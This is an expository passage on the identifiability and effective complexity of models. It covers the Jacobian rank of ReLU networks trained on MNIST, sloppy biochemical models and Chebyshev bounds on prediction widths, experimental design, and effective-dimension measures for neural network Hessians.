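Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured these ranks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their networks had three hidden layers of equal width and ten outputs, one for each digit. They trained on 6,000 images, then computed the rank on three sets of inputs: the training images, 20,000 test images, and 20,000 or 40,000 random Gaussian vectors. A network of width 30 has 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden units, so its rank is at most 25,630.

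The first experiment varied the width from 1 to 85, which raised the number of parameters from 809 to 82,205. The trained networks almost always reached the maximum rank on the random vectors, but the rank was lower on real images, and the shortfall grew with the width. Training and test images gave nearly the same rank below 21,185 parameters (width 25). Above that, the rank was higher on the test images.

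The authors infer that identifying the parameters of these networks would take inputs from outside the distribution. The evidence is strongest for the narrower networks, where a test set more than three times the size of the training set hardly raised the rank, so more images of digits probably wouldn't have raised it much either. In the wider networks the rank was still rising with the number of images, so 20,000 may be too few to measure what the whole distribution reveals. At the largest widths, the size of the training set also accounts for part of the gap. The networks give ten outputs per image, so 6,000 images cannot give a rank above 60,000, but the maximum is 60,070 at width 65 and 81,950 at width 85.

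The rank is lower on digits partly because some pixels are black in every image, so the first-layer weights attached to them can change without affecting the outputs on those images. Gaussian vectors have no constant coordinates. They also reach regions of input space that digit images never enter, and so switch units that stay always on or always off across the images.

### How training changes the rank

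The rank can change even if the inputs stay the same. In a second experiment, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained a network of width 30 for 3,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The rank on the training images fell throughout, although the network classified all of them correctly from epoch 120 onwards. The rank on the test images fell more slowly. Even on 20,000 random vectors, the rank dropped from the maximum of 25,630 to 24,769, a larger drop than most of their other networks showed.

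They explain this fall by the shape of the set of outputs that the network can produce. For example, the outputs of the network with one hidden unit in the table above can only rise or only fall across the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It can match the targets 0, 1 and 3 exactly, at a setting of rank 3, but it cannot match the targets 0, 1 and 0. Its best least-squares fits to those targets are 0, ½ and ½ and the mirror image ½, ½ and 0, both of rank 2. These low-rank outputs lie on the edge of the reachable set, and the best fit to a target outside the set often lies on that edge.

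A network that classifies every training image correctly still has targets it can't reach, because the softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. The loss therefore stays slightly above zero, and training keeps pushing the network towards those targets. The paper illustrates this mechanism with a schematic drawing and reports measurements consistent with it, but doesn't prove that training must lower the rank.

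In two further experiments, the authors changed the data. In one, they added Gaussian noise to the pixels, at levels from 0.001 to 1, then clipped each pixel value to the range 0 to 1. They trained a new network of width 30 at each noise level, and every network fitted its training images perfectly. The rank on the training images rose with the noise and came close to the maximum as the noise level approached 1. On the test images, it rose at lower noise levels.

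Gaussian noise of any size can move any pixel to any value between 0 and 1, so the support is the whole 784-dimensional cube at every noise level above zero. A larger support therefore can't explain this rise, but the density does change with the noise level. With little noise, nearly all the images stay close to the originals, and a sample of 6,000 rarely reaches the regions that would raise the rank. The networks' parameters also differ between noise levels, so the inputs may not account for the whole rise.

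The other experiment kept the images the same but randomized up to 4,500 of the 6,000 training labels. At width 30, the rank rose as the number of random labels went from 0 to 500, then stayed roughly level. At widths 50 and 60 the increase was clearer, especially on the training images. The labels don't appear in the Jacobian, so they can affect the rank only through the parameters that training finds.

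### Numerical rank

In exact arithmetic, a parameter change counts towards the rank even if its effect is tiny, which is why the quadratic has rank 3 on both intervals. A numerical calculation needs a threshold below which it treats the Jacobian's singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ) as zero.

The choice of threshold can change the computed rank. For the quadratic on the inputs −0.0005, 0 and 0.0005, the smallest singular value is about a ten-millionth of the largest. With default settings, the numerical library NumPy computes a rank of 3 in double precision and 2 in single precision. The default threshold grows with the size of the matrix. For a Jacobian with 60,000 rows, it is about 0.7% of the largest singular value in single precision and about one part in 75 billion in double precision.

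Bona-Pellissier and colleagues computed their ranks with standard NumPy and PyTorch routines. Some parameter directions that appear to have no effect on the outputs for the digit images may therefore have a small effect.

### Rank and capacity

The capacity of a family of functions is usually defined through shattering. A family shatters a set of inputs if one threshold can be chosen for each input so that the functions produce every combination of outputs above and below the thresholds. The pseudodimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. The persistent pseudodimension is a local version that measures the largest set a model can shatter using only parameter settings within an arbitrarily small distance of a given one.

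For a model with one output, the persistent pseudodimension is at least as large as the functional dimension. If r inputs have independent rows in the Jacobian, small parameter changes can move their r outputs in any combination of directions, including all 2^r combinations of up and down. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a similar result for the fat-shattering dimension, which also requires the outputs to differ from their thresholds by at least a fixed margin.

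The reverse inequality can fail. A model with a single parameter t, whose output is t at one input and t² at another, has functional dimension at most 1. With thresholds of 0 for the first input and ε² for the second, the values t = −2ε, −ε/2, ε/2 and 2ε produce all four combinations of above and below. Shrinking ε brings these values as close to zero as we like, so the persistent pseudodimension at t = 0 is at least 2. This model is not a ReLU network, but it shows that functional dimension does not in general limit how many inputs a model can shatter, because it counts independent directions without measuring how the outputs curve as the parameters change.

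Guarantees about the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and on new data, need an upper limit on capacity, but rank gives only a lower one. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues say that a formal connection between functional dimension and the generalisation gap is still missing. Their measurements don't suggest a simple relationship between rank and test error. As the width grew from 12 to 85, the rank on real images rose and the test error fell from 10.1% to 5.8%. When they randomised the labels at width 30, the rank also rose, but the test error increased from 8% to 73%.

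## Near agreement on a bounded region: sloppy models

The quadratic has rank 3 on both [−1, 1] and [−0.1, 0.1], yet estimating c₂ takes about 10,000 times as many observations on the narrow interval. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix capture this difference. For inputs uniform on [−a, a], x² averages a²/3, x⁴ averages a⁴/5 and the odd powers average zero, so the matrix has the rows

(1, 0, a²/3), (0, a²/3, 0) and (a²/3, 0, a⁴/5).

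One eigenvalue is a²/3, which belongs to c₁. The other two have the sum 1 + a⁴/5 and the product 4a⁴/45. Working these out, and doing the same for the two-point distribution, gives:

| Inputs | Largest eigenvalue | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1.12 | 0.33 | 0.079 |
| Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 1.00 | 0.0033 | 0.0000089 |
| −0.1 or 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |

For small a, the eigenvalues are close to 1, a²/3 and 4a⁴/45, so each further power of x multiplies the eigenvalue by roughly a². On the narrow interval, the middle eigenvalue is 1/300 of the largest, and the smallest is 1/375 of the middle one.

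A model is sloppy if its Fisher eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. Parameter combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. A sloppy combination with a small enough eigenvalue is a free direction within the tolerance.

### Where sloppiness was found

The physicists Kevin Brown and James Sethna introduced the term in the early 2000s for models of biochemical networks with many poorly known parameters. The standard example comes from *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (2004), in which they and their colleagues modelled how a line of rat tumour cells responds to two growth factors, EGF and NGF. The model has 48 unknown parameters, mostly reaction rates. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White,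 Tolman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team fitted these parameters to 63 data points. The model fitted reasonably well, and later experiments confirmed some of its predictions, but the data left the individual parameters uncertain by factors of 50 to a million.

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 17 published models. They assumed noise-free, continuous measurements of every chemical species in the model, but the eigenvalues still spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Physicists have since found similar spectra in models of particle accelerators, insect flight and the forces between atoms.

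A much simpler model shows how parameters can compensate for each other. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) uses a sum of decaying exponentials, such as the total radioactivity of a mixture. With two terms, the output at time t is e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t). Decay rates of 1 and 3 give nearly the same output as rates of 2 and 2 at t = 0.1 (1.646 and 1.637), but not at t = 1 (0.418 and 0.271). Over a short enough time, the output is approximately 2 − (θ₁ + θ₂)t, so only the sum of the two rates matters.

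If most parameter combinations hardly matter under given conditions, a smaller model should do nearly as well there. Transtrum and colleagues describe a method that finds such a model by repeatedly taking the least important combination to an extreme value, where it drops out of the equations. The method reduced the growth-factor model from 29 differential equations with 48 parameters to six equations with 12. The small model fits the same data and makes the same predictions as the original. One of its parameters combines seven of the original ones by multiplication and division.

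### The ribbon of possible predictions

Eigenvalues describe the effect of small parameter changes around one setting. To describe the model's predictions across all settings, we can list its outputs at N chosen inputs. Each setting then corresponds to a point in an N-dimensional space, and these points together form the set of possible predictions. In a sloppy model, this set is long in one direction, much narrower in the next, much thinner again in the one after that, and so on. Physicists call this shape a hyperribbon.

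Each width measures how far the predictions can move in one direction when the parameters range over all their allowed values. If a width is much smaller than the noise, no parameter change in that direction, however large, has a detectable effect on these outputs.

Interpolation is one explanation for the ribbon's shape. Fixing the model's output at one input leaves only a slice of the ribbon, containing the parameter settings that give that output. If the functions are smooth, each further fixed output also restricts the outputs at nearby inputs, so the slices shrink quickly. The 2021 review by Quinn and colleagues makes this precise for functions whose nth derivative never exceeds n! on the interval. The polynomial of degree n − 1 through n values of such a function differs from it at x by at most the product of the distances from x to the n inputs. Two parameter settings that agree at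 all n inputs share this polynomial, so their outputs at x differ by at most twice that product.

When two models agree exactly at five evenly spaced inputs, including both endpoints of the interval, the largest possible difference between them is about 0.23 on [−1, 1] and 0.0000023 on [−0.1, 0.1]. Exact agreement at a few points therefore guarantees near agreement throughout a short interval, but not far outside it.

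### Why a bounded region makes the ribbon thin

A smooth function on an interval is close to a polynomial of low degree, because high powers of x are close to combinations of lower ones. On [−1, 1], for example, some polynomial of degree 8 is within 0.002 of x¹⁰ everywhere, and on [−0.1, 0.1] the best one is within about 2 × 10⁻¹³. If a change in a model's parameters alters the coefficient of x¹⁰ and the lower coefficients are free to compensate, the model's output on the interval barely changes.

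Quinn, Wilber and colleagues (2018), in *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models*, turn this idea into a bound on the widths. Rescale the interval to [−1, 1] and write the model's output as

f(x, w) = c₀(w) + c₁(w)T₁(x) + c₂(w)T₂(x) + …,

where Tⱼ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree j. The first few are T₁ = x, T₂ = 2x² − 1 and T₃ = 4x³ − 3x, and all of them stay between −1 and 1 on the interval. The parameters w affect the output only through the coefficients cⱼ.

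How fast these coefficients shrink depends on how far beyond the interval the function stays analytic in the complex plane. Let ρ be the sum of the two semi-axes of an ellipse in that plane with foci at −1 and 1. If, for every parameter setting, the function is analytic inside this ellipse and its absolute value there is at most M, then |cⱼ| ≤ 2Mρ⁻ʲ for every j ≥ 1. The proof substitutes x = (z + 1/z)/2, which turns Tⱼ into (zʲ + z⁻ʲ)/2 and the ellipse into a circle of radius ρ, and then applies the usual formula for power series coefficients on that circle.

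The bound on the widths follows in three steps:

- Cut the series off after N terms. The remaining terms add up to at most 2Mρ^(1−N)/(ρ − 1) at any input.
- Multiply each coefficient cⱼ by ρʲ. The rescaled coefficients all have size at most 2M, so they lie inside a ball of radius M√(4N − 3).
- Map this ball to the outputs at the N inputs. The map multiplies the jth rescaled coefficient by ρ⁻ʲ and then by values of Tⱼ, which are at most 1 in size. It therefore squashes the ball into an ellipsoid whose axes shrink geometrically.

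The set of possible predictions lies inside a slightly larger ellipsoid, whose jth width, for j from 2 to N, is at most

2M√(4N² − 3N) · ρ^(2−j)/√(ρ² − 1) + 4Mρ^(1−N)/(ρ − 1).

The second term comes from cutting off the series. Apart from that term, the bound on each width is smaller than the previous one by a factor of ρ. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so adding parameters can't widen the ribbon beyond this limit as long as the functions stay equally smooth and bounded.

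Suppose the singularity closest to the interval is at x = 2. On [−1, 1], the ellipse through 2 has ρ = 2 + √3, or about 3.7. Stretching [−0.1, 0.1] to [−1, 1] moves the singularity to 20, so ρ becomes 20 + √399, or about 40. The theorem applies only if the function is bounded inside the ellipse, so the usable ρ is just below these values. From the second width to the tenth, the main term of the bound shrinks by a factor of about 38,000 on the wide interval and 6.5 trillion on the narrow one.

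Suppose a model has 200 parameters and its output is a sum of 100 terms aₖ/(bₖ − x), with every bₖ at least 2 and the sizes of the aₖ adding up to at most 1. On [−1, 1], every function in this family is within 0.0007 of a polynomial of degree 5, which has six coefficients. On [−0.1, 0.1], a straight line, which has two coefficients, is as accurate. Both bounds come from adding up the remainders of Chebyshev series, using the exact formula for the coefficients of 1/(b − x). For someone who can measure outputs only to within 0.001, the model's effective complexity is therefore at most about six parameters on the wide interval and two on the narrow one. At x = 1.9, outside both intervals, a single term with a = 1 gives 10 if b = 2 but 0.9 if b = 3.

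Quinn, Wilber and colleagues compared the predicted decay with three models: a sum of 11 exponentials, the speed of an enzyme-catalysed reaction and the number of people infected in an epidemic. They evaluated each at 11 points. All three satisfied the same smoothness condition, for which ρ is about 3.8, and their widths fell at close to the predicted rate.

Sloppiness doesn't require a mix of fast and slow processes, although such a mix would also produce a large range of eigenvalues and can add to sloppiness. The review by Quinn and colleagues suggests testing this by setting every rate constant in a sloppy biochemical network to one. The eigenvalues still spread roughly evenly over many orders of magnitude.

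### Where the bound is weak

A function can be smooth on the whole real line but have a singularity near it in the complex plane. The singularities of tanh(wx) nearest the real line are at ±iπ/(2w). On [−1, 1], ρ is about 3.4 when w = 1 but only 1.02 when w = 100, so in the second case the bound hardly shrinks from one width to the next. Shortening the interval to [−0.1, 0.1] with w = 100 raises ρ only to 1.17. A tanh network is therefore sure to be sloppy on a bounded interval only if its input weights are not too large for the interval's length.

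ReLU networks aren't analytic at their kinks, so they have no such ρ when a kink lies inside the interval. The Chebyshev coefficients of |x| fall only like 1/j², and shrinking the interval around zero leaves their relative sizes unchanged, because rescaling x only multiplies |x| by a constant. If the smaller interval excludes the kink, the function is exactly linear there. Different parameter settings can then agree exactly on the interval rather than nearly, because some changes to the parameters of units that never switch there have no effect on the function.

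The bound also weakens as the number of input variables grows. With two inputs, such as time and temperature, there are j + 1 independent polynomial terms of degree j instead of one, so the bound on the tenth width falls like ρ⁻³ rather than ρ⁻⁸. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, polynomials of degree 2 or less have 308,505 coefficients, far more than the 25,720 parameters of the width-30 networks. Smoothness alone therefore gives little reason to expect those networks to be sloppy, although the distribution of the images can make them so.

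### Rescaling the parameters

Fisher eigenvalues depend on the choice of units. In the quadratic example, measuring x in tenths changed them. Transtrum and colleagues point out that a suitable linear change of parameters can turn any Fisher matrix with no zero eigenvalues into any other such matrix. The eigenvalue spectrum by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model is simple.

Taking logarithms of the parameters removes the dependence on units, because the derivatives then measure the effect of a percentage change. The widths of the ribbon are the same for any choice of parameters, because they are distances between predictions. Transtrum and colleagues report that, with logarithmic parameters, the square roots of the eigenvalues approximate these widths well.

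This answer works only if the widths are finite. Many nonlinear models have finite widths naturally. For example, a decaying exponential stays between 0 and 1 even as its decay rate goes to zero or infinity. The quadratic's widths are infinite because its coefficients, and therefore its outputs, can grow without limit. If we require c₀² + c₁² + c₂² to be at most 1, the set of predictions becomes an ellipsoid with root-mean-square widths of 2.1, 1.2 and 0.56 on [−1, 1], and 2, 0.12 and 0.006 on [−0.1, 0.1]. But restricting the rescaled coefficients in the same way would give different widths. So for linear models, calling one interval sloppier than another requires a reason to consider some coefficient values plausible and others not. The constant M plays this role in the theorem.

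### Sloppy parameters can still be identifiable

Sloppiness depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, whereas the precision of an estimate depends on their absolute size and the amount of data. With n independent observations and noise of variance one, the total information about a direction is n times its eigenvalue. On the narrow interval, 11 million observations reduce the standard error of c₂ to about 0.1. All the coefficients are then estimated precisely, but the model is just as sloppy as before because the largest eigenvalue is still over 100,000 times the smallest. With inputs of −0.1 or 0.1, the model is unidentifiable because one direction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, but it is not sloppy because the other two eigenvalues differ only by a factor of 100.

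Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, found the same distinction in biochemical models, including a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. When they simulated measurements of only the first and last substances, the eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude. Measuring all 14 substances, with the same total of 56 data points, reduced the span to about six orders. Starting from measurements of seven substances, they then added two experiments designed to maximise the smallest eigenvalue. The model was still sloppy, but the confidence intervals averaged 4.7% of the parameter values, and the largest was 10.5%.

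Reducing sloppiness can even be the wrong goal. For a network of six genes, Chis and colleagues designed one set of experiments to maximise the smallest eigenvalue and another to make the eigenvalues as equal as possible. The second set gave a ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue more than 20 times higher, so the model was less sloppy, but the average confidence interval was wider, at 23% compared with 17%.

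White and colleagues use a threshold instead of a ratio. They call a combination identifiable if its eigenvalue, summed over all the data and measured in units of the noise, is well above one. The number of identifiable combinations therefore depends on the experiment, and this is the dependence on the support that matters for effective complexity.

### Widening the conditions in the growth-factor model

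If data from a bounded region leave some parameters undetermined, data from a larger or better-placed region should help determine them. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010), in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, tested this on the 48-parameter growth-factor model. Their inputs were experimental conditions. Each candidate experiment combined doses of EGF and NGF with up to three changes that each raised or lowered one protein's level in the cell by a factor of 100. They simulated all 164,500 candidates.

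The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. The team then repeatedly added whichever experiment helped most in combination with those already chosen. Five experiments were enough to determine all 48 directions, and all 48 individual parameters, to within 10%.

The choice of conditions mattered more than their number. Twenty experiments picked at random did not determine every direction, and neither did the 20 that were most informative individually, because these tended to provide the same information. Varying only the growth factor doses determined 25 directions, and two such experiments were enough to determine all 25.

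Enzymes show how the chosen experiments worked. The model gives the speed of a typical reaction as kS/(K + S), where S is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on, k is the maximum speed, and K is the concentration that gives half of it. If S is far below K, the speed is approximately (k/K)S, so k and K affect it only through their ratio. For k = K = 100 and k = K = 200, the speeds are 0.990 and 0.995 at S = 1, but 91 and 167 at S = 1,000. In normal cells, many of the model's enzymes work at low S, and some of the selected experiments raised S enough to estimate k and K separately.

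The Chebyshev bound describes the same change. The speed has a singularity at S = −K, so with K = 100, ρ is about 400 when S ranges from 0 to 1, but only 1.9 when S ranges from 0 to 1,000.

Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna object in *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”* (2011) that part of the improvement came from having many more effective data points. White and colleagues used 7,000 data points for the five experiments, over 100 times as many as in the original fit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Apgar and colleagues held the effective amount of data fixed as they added experiments, and the random selections still failed.

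Apgar and colleagues also used the true parameter values to choose the experiments, which nobody could do in practice. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, used fitted values instead. They simulated noisy data from the model, fitted the parameters, used the fit to choose the next experiment, and repeated these steps. Six experiments beyond the initial one brought every parameter's uncertainty below 10%. On average, about two of the 48 estimates were off by more than 10%, and none by more than 30%. The fitted models also predicted the results of untested experiments accurately.

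### When the model is incomplete

In these simulations, the fitted model had exactly the same equations as the system that produced the data. Real models omit details, which can be undetectable for the same reason that sloppy parameters are.

Suppose the true function is a quadratic plus x⁴, and we fit a quadratic to plenty of data. On [−0.1, 0.1], the missing term is at most 0.0001. The fitted c₂ is too high by only 0.0086, and the prediction at x = 0 is too low by 0.0000086. On [−1, 1], the data determine c₂ much more precisely, but the estimate is too high by 0.86 because the x² term partly compensates for the missing x⁴. The prediction at x = 0 is now too low by 0.086, 10,000 times the earlier error. Widening the interval therefore makes the quadratic less accurate on [−0.1, 0.1].

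White and colleagues found a similar effect in the growth-factor model. The model's formula for enzyme speed approximates a two-step process in which the enzyme binds a molecule and then converts it. They built a 70-parameter model with both steps to stand in for reality. Fitting it to simulated data from the original conditions left many of its parameters undetermined, and they chose values for which the approximation should be accurate to within 10% for each reaction. They then used the detailed model to simulate the five experiments of Apgar and colleagues, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

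With 7,000 data points and a correct model, the sum of squared errors, in units of the noise variance, should be about 7,000. It was typically over 100,000 and never below 96,000. White and colleagues summarise the excess by f, the ratio of the model's own error to the measurement noise. Here f was 3.7. Combining the two errors makes the effective error bars √(1 + f²), or 3.8, times as wide as noise alone would. The simulated measurements had 10% errors, so the effective error was nearly 40%. One standard deviation either side of a prediction then covered almost the whole range of possible values.

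The model had lost its predictive power, even though its parameters were still much better determined than in the original fit. Their uncertainty was below 40%, whereas some had previously been uncertain by a factor of a million.

Under the five new experiments, the detailed model had about 60 eigenvalues above one. White and colleagues conclude that any adequate model would need about 60 parameters, more than the 48 available. The 12-parameter model had been enough under the original conditions, so changing the conditions raised the number of parameters needed to describe the same cells about fivefold.

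Since this "reality" was itself a model, the result shows only that such a failure can happen. The second case uses real measurements. White and colleagues used a six-parameter model of DNA repair to study how cells in the intestines of mice survive two doses of radiation. In the first 19 experiments, survival depended on whether the larger dose came before or after the smaller one, and the model reproduced this difference. Its error f was 0.76 ± 0.41, less than two standard deviations from zero.

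To determine the parameters better, White and colleagues simulated 21,870 possible combinations of dose and timing. They selected nine, carried them out on mice and repeated seven experiments as a check, which brought the total to 35. The model fitted to all 35 experiments had an f of 2.0, with an uncertainty of 0.33, and no longer predicted the effect of dose order. Nobody knows which missing mechanism is responsible. White and colleagues suggest that repair involves several processes with different speeds and that the model includes too few of them.

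These results are compatible with those of Hagen and colleagues, who showed that widening the range of experimental conditions improves both parameter estimates and predictions when the equations are right. White and colleagues recommend designing experiments only within the range of conditions where the model is an accurate approximation. They acknowledge that this range is hard to know in advance. A model can fit every measurement under the original conditions without revealing where it will fail.

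## Effective dimension and the spectrum of the data

White and colleagues counted a parameter combination as identifiable if its eigenvalue, summed over the data, was well above one. An effective dimension is a count of this kind with the scale written into the definition. For Fisher eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₚ and a chosen scale α > 0, the usual version is

d(α) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

A direction adds almost 1 to the sum when its eigenvalue is far above α, ½ when its eigenvalue equals α, and almost 0 when its eigenvalue is far below α. As α goes to zero, the sum rises to the rank of the matrix.

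Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trace the idea of effective dimension to work on smooth curve fitting from 1979. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992 to measure how many weight combinations the data had determined. Statisticians also use it, often calling it "effective degrees of freedom", for ridge regression and for kernel methods, which fit linear models on a very large set of features.

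### What α stands for

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the mean squared error plus a penalty of α times the sum of the squared coefficients. Along the ith eigenvector of F, the penalty multiplies the unpenalised estimate by λᵢ/(λᵢ + α). The sum of these factors, d(α), also measures how strongly the fitted values respond to their own targets. Raising one target by 1 and refitting the model raises its output at that input, and d(α) is the sum of these rises over all the data points. Without a penalty, this sum is the rank of F.

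MacKay's reading is Bayesian. Suppose that each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with variance τ², the noise has variance s², and there are n observations. The data then remove a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) of the prior variance along the ith eigenvector, with

α = s²/(nτ²).

If the noise and the prior both have variance one, α is 1/n, so α = 0.001 corresponds to a thousand observations. α depends on how noisy the data are, how many observations there are, and how large we expected the coefficients to be, so it isn't a property of the model.

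### The quadratic again

With the eigenvalues already computed for the three supports, the counts are:

| Inputs | Rank | α = 0.1 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 3 | 2.13 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 3 | 0.94 | 1.78 | 2.90 |
| −0.1 or 0.1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 2.00 |

At α = 0.001, moving the inputs from the narrow interval to its two endpoints lowers the rank from 3 to 2 but raises the effective dimension from 1.78 to 1.91. The slope c₁ has its largest effect at the endpoints. The average of x² is 0.01 there and 0.0033 on the interval, so the contribution of c₁ rises from 0.77 to 0.91. The combination that becomes completely free had contributed less than 0.01, so losing it barely lowers the total.

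The order reverses when α falls below about 0.0002, which corresponds to roughly 5,000 observations. The interval then has the larger effective dimension because it provides enough data to constrain c₂, which the endpoints can never do. A smaller support can therefore have a larger effective dimension, and the order of two supports can depend on the amount of data.

### A sharp cut-off

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, use a threshold instead. They count the eigenvalues that satisfy

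|λᵢ| ≥ ε/(2(n − 1)),

where n is the number of training examples and ε is a constant. With a cut-off of 0.001, the quadratic gets 3, 2 and 2 on the three supports. With a cut-off of 0.005 it gets 3, 1 and 2.

Their eigenvalues, like those of Maddox and colleagues, come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For squared error (halved, so that the constants match), the Hessian is the sample Fisher matrix plus an average of the model's residuals times the second derivatives of its outputs. This extra term is zero for any model that is linear in its parameters, like the quadratic, and small for a network that fits its data closely. For other models it can make eigenvalues negative, which causes problems in the gradual formula. With α = 0.001, for example, an eigenvalue of −0.0009 would contribute −9.

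The threshold comes from a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about the error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from some distribution. The guarantee gets weaker as this distribution moves away from a prior. Along directions with small eigenvalues, the weights can vary as widely as under the prior without raising the training loss much. *Learning Capacity* (2023) explains that the training data strongly constrain only the counted combinations.

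### From the inputs to the eigenvalues

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to w is the input itself, so

F = E[xxᵀ].

The entry in row j and column k of the matrix is the average product of input coordinates j and k. If the inputs have mean zero, the matrix is their covariance matrix. For squared error it is also the Hessian, whatever the targets are, so the model has the same spectrum as the data, except that with C outputs each eigenvalue appears C times.

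An eigenvalue of zero means that the inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, as they do when a pixel is black in every image. A small eigenvalue means that they stay close to such a subspace. For two neighbouring pixels with mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the data carry 199 times as much information about w₁ + w₂ as about w₁ − w₂. At α = 0.1, the effective dimension is 1.04. If the pixel values are Gaussian, their support is the whole plane, so the low effective dimension can't be inferred from the support alone.

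Real data have many such directions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, computed eigenvalues for the pixels of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), for numerical representations of text from Wikipedia, and for recordings of birds. After a sharp initial drop, the eigenvalues were spread over a very large range, almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. Yang and colleagues call such data sloppy, by analogy with sloppy models.

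Suppose we add a vector u to the incoming weights of one first-layer unit in a deep network. To first order, the output at x changes by δ(x)(u·x), where δ(x) is the sensitivity of the output to that unit's pre-activation. If |δ(x)| never exceeds B, the mean squared change is at most B² · uᵀE[xxᵀ]u. So if the inputs barely vary along u, changing any first-layer unit's weights along u has little effect on the output.

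Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for every layer. Their bound on one layer's block of the Fisher matrix multiplies the eigenvalues of E[hhᵀ], where h is the vector of activations entering the layer, by a factor that depends on the size of the weights in later layers. That factor is the same for all the eigenvalues, so the bound has the same relative spread as the activations' spectrum. In the first layer, the activations are the inputs. In later layers, the argument works only if the activations are sloppy too, which the theorem doesn't establish. They also trained a residual network (an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers) on CIFAR-10 and found that the spectra of its inputs, activations, Fisher matrix and Hessian were all sloppy.

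They also bound the trace of the whole Fisher matrix and of the Hessian by the trace of E[xxᵀ] times a factor made of the weights' norms. This result is weaker because a trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the bound limits their total without requiring them to be uneven.

When a network has more than one layer, the Hessian's eigenvalues depend on the labels as well as the inputs, because the labels affect the weights that training finds. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive these eigenvalues for linear networks of any depth and width on any dataset. For classifiers trained with squared error, the sharpness of the solution depends directly on the share of examples in the most common class.

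### Counts on trained networks

Using their threshold, Yang and colleagues found that a network with about 0.8 million parameters, trained on MNIST, had an effective dimension of about 2,500, or 0.3% of the parameter count. From the same spectrum they computed a PAC-Bayes bound of 32% on the error of a two-layer network with 600 hidden neurons. Guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, so the bound guarantees better accuracy than guessing, which a bound based on the parameter count would not. The bound is still loose, since the much smaller networks of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues had test errors of 6% to 10%.

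If sloppy data cause the sloppy spectrum, networks trained on non-sloppy inputs shouldn't have one. Yang and colleagues report that networks trained on atypical datasets with non-sloppy inputs did lack the spread of small eigenvalues, and that they also generalised poorly. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) had earlier compared MNIST with random patterns on the same architecture and found very different eigenvalues both before and after training. The difference before training is good evidence that the inputs themselves shape the spectrum, since the network hadn't yet learned anything. The poor generalisation is harder to interpret, because a dataset with unusual inputs can also pose a harder problem.

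The test loss of some networks falls, rises and then falls again as the networks get wider. To study this, Maddox and colleagues trained residual networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a photograph dataset with 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to reach almost zero training loss, adding more width lowered both the effective dimension and the test loss. In the digit networks of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, the rank on real images rose with width while the test error fell, so effective dimension and rank can move in opposite directions.

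Moving the weights along the Hessian's smallest-eigenvalue directions left the predictions almost unchanged on both the training and test images. One would hope for this when both sets come from the same distribution, but it isn't evidence about images from other distributions.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent measurements in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*. They trained a ReLU network with 51,712 parameters on 4,096 inputs from a four-dimensional surface inside a 100-dimensional space. Their count sums the squares of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), which makes it somewhat lower (1.59 instead of 1.78 for the quadratic on the narrow interval at α = 0.001). With α near 0.01, the median count over ten runs fell from 12.6 before training to 3.52 after it, on the same inputs. Part of this fall might come from the weight penalty, since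 smaller weights make all the eigenvalues smaller. But after training the eigenvalues also dropped off much faster from largest to smallest, which uniform shrinkage wouldn't cause.

They also explain how the shape of the support limits the count. Suppose that K balls of radius ε cover the gradients g(x) of all the training inputs. The gradients then lie within ε of a subspace of dimension at most K, so the eigenvalues beyond the Kth add up to at most ε². Each eigenvalue contributes at most 1 to the count and at most λᵢ/α, which gives

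count ≤ K + ε²/α.

For the quadratic on the narrow interval, the average squared distance to a single centre at (1, 0, 0) is about 0.0034. At α = 0.1 the count is therefore at most 1.03, and its exact value is 0.94.

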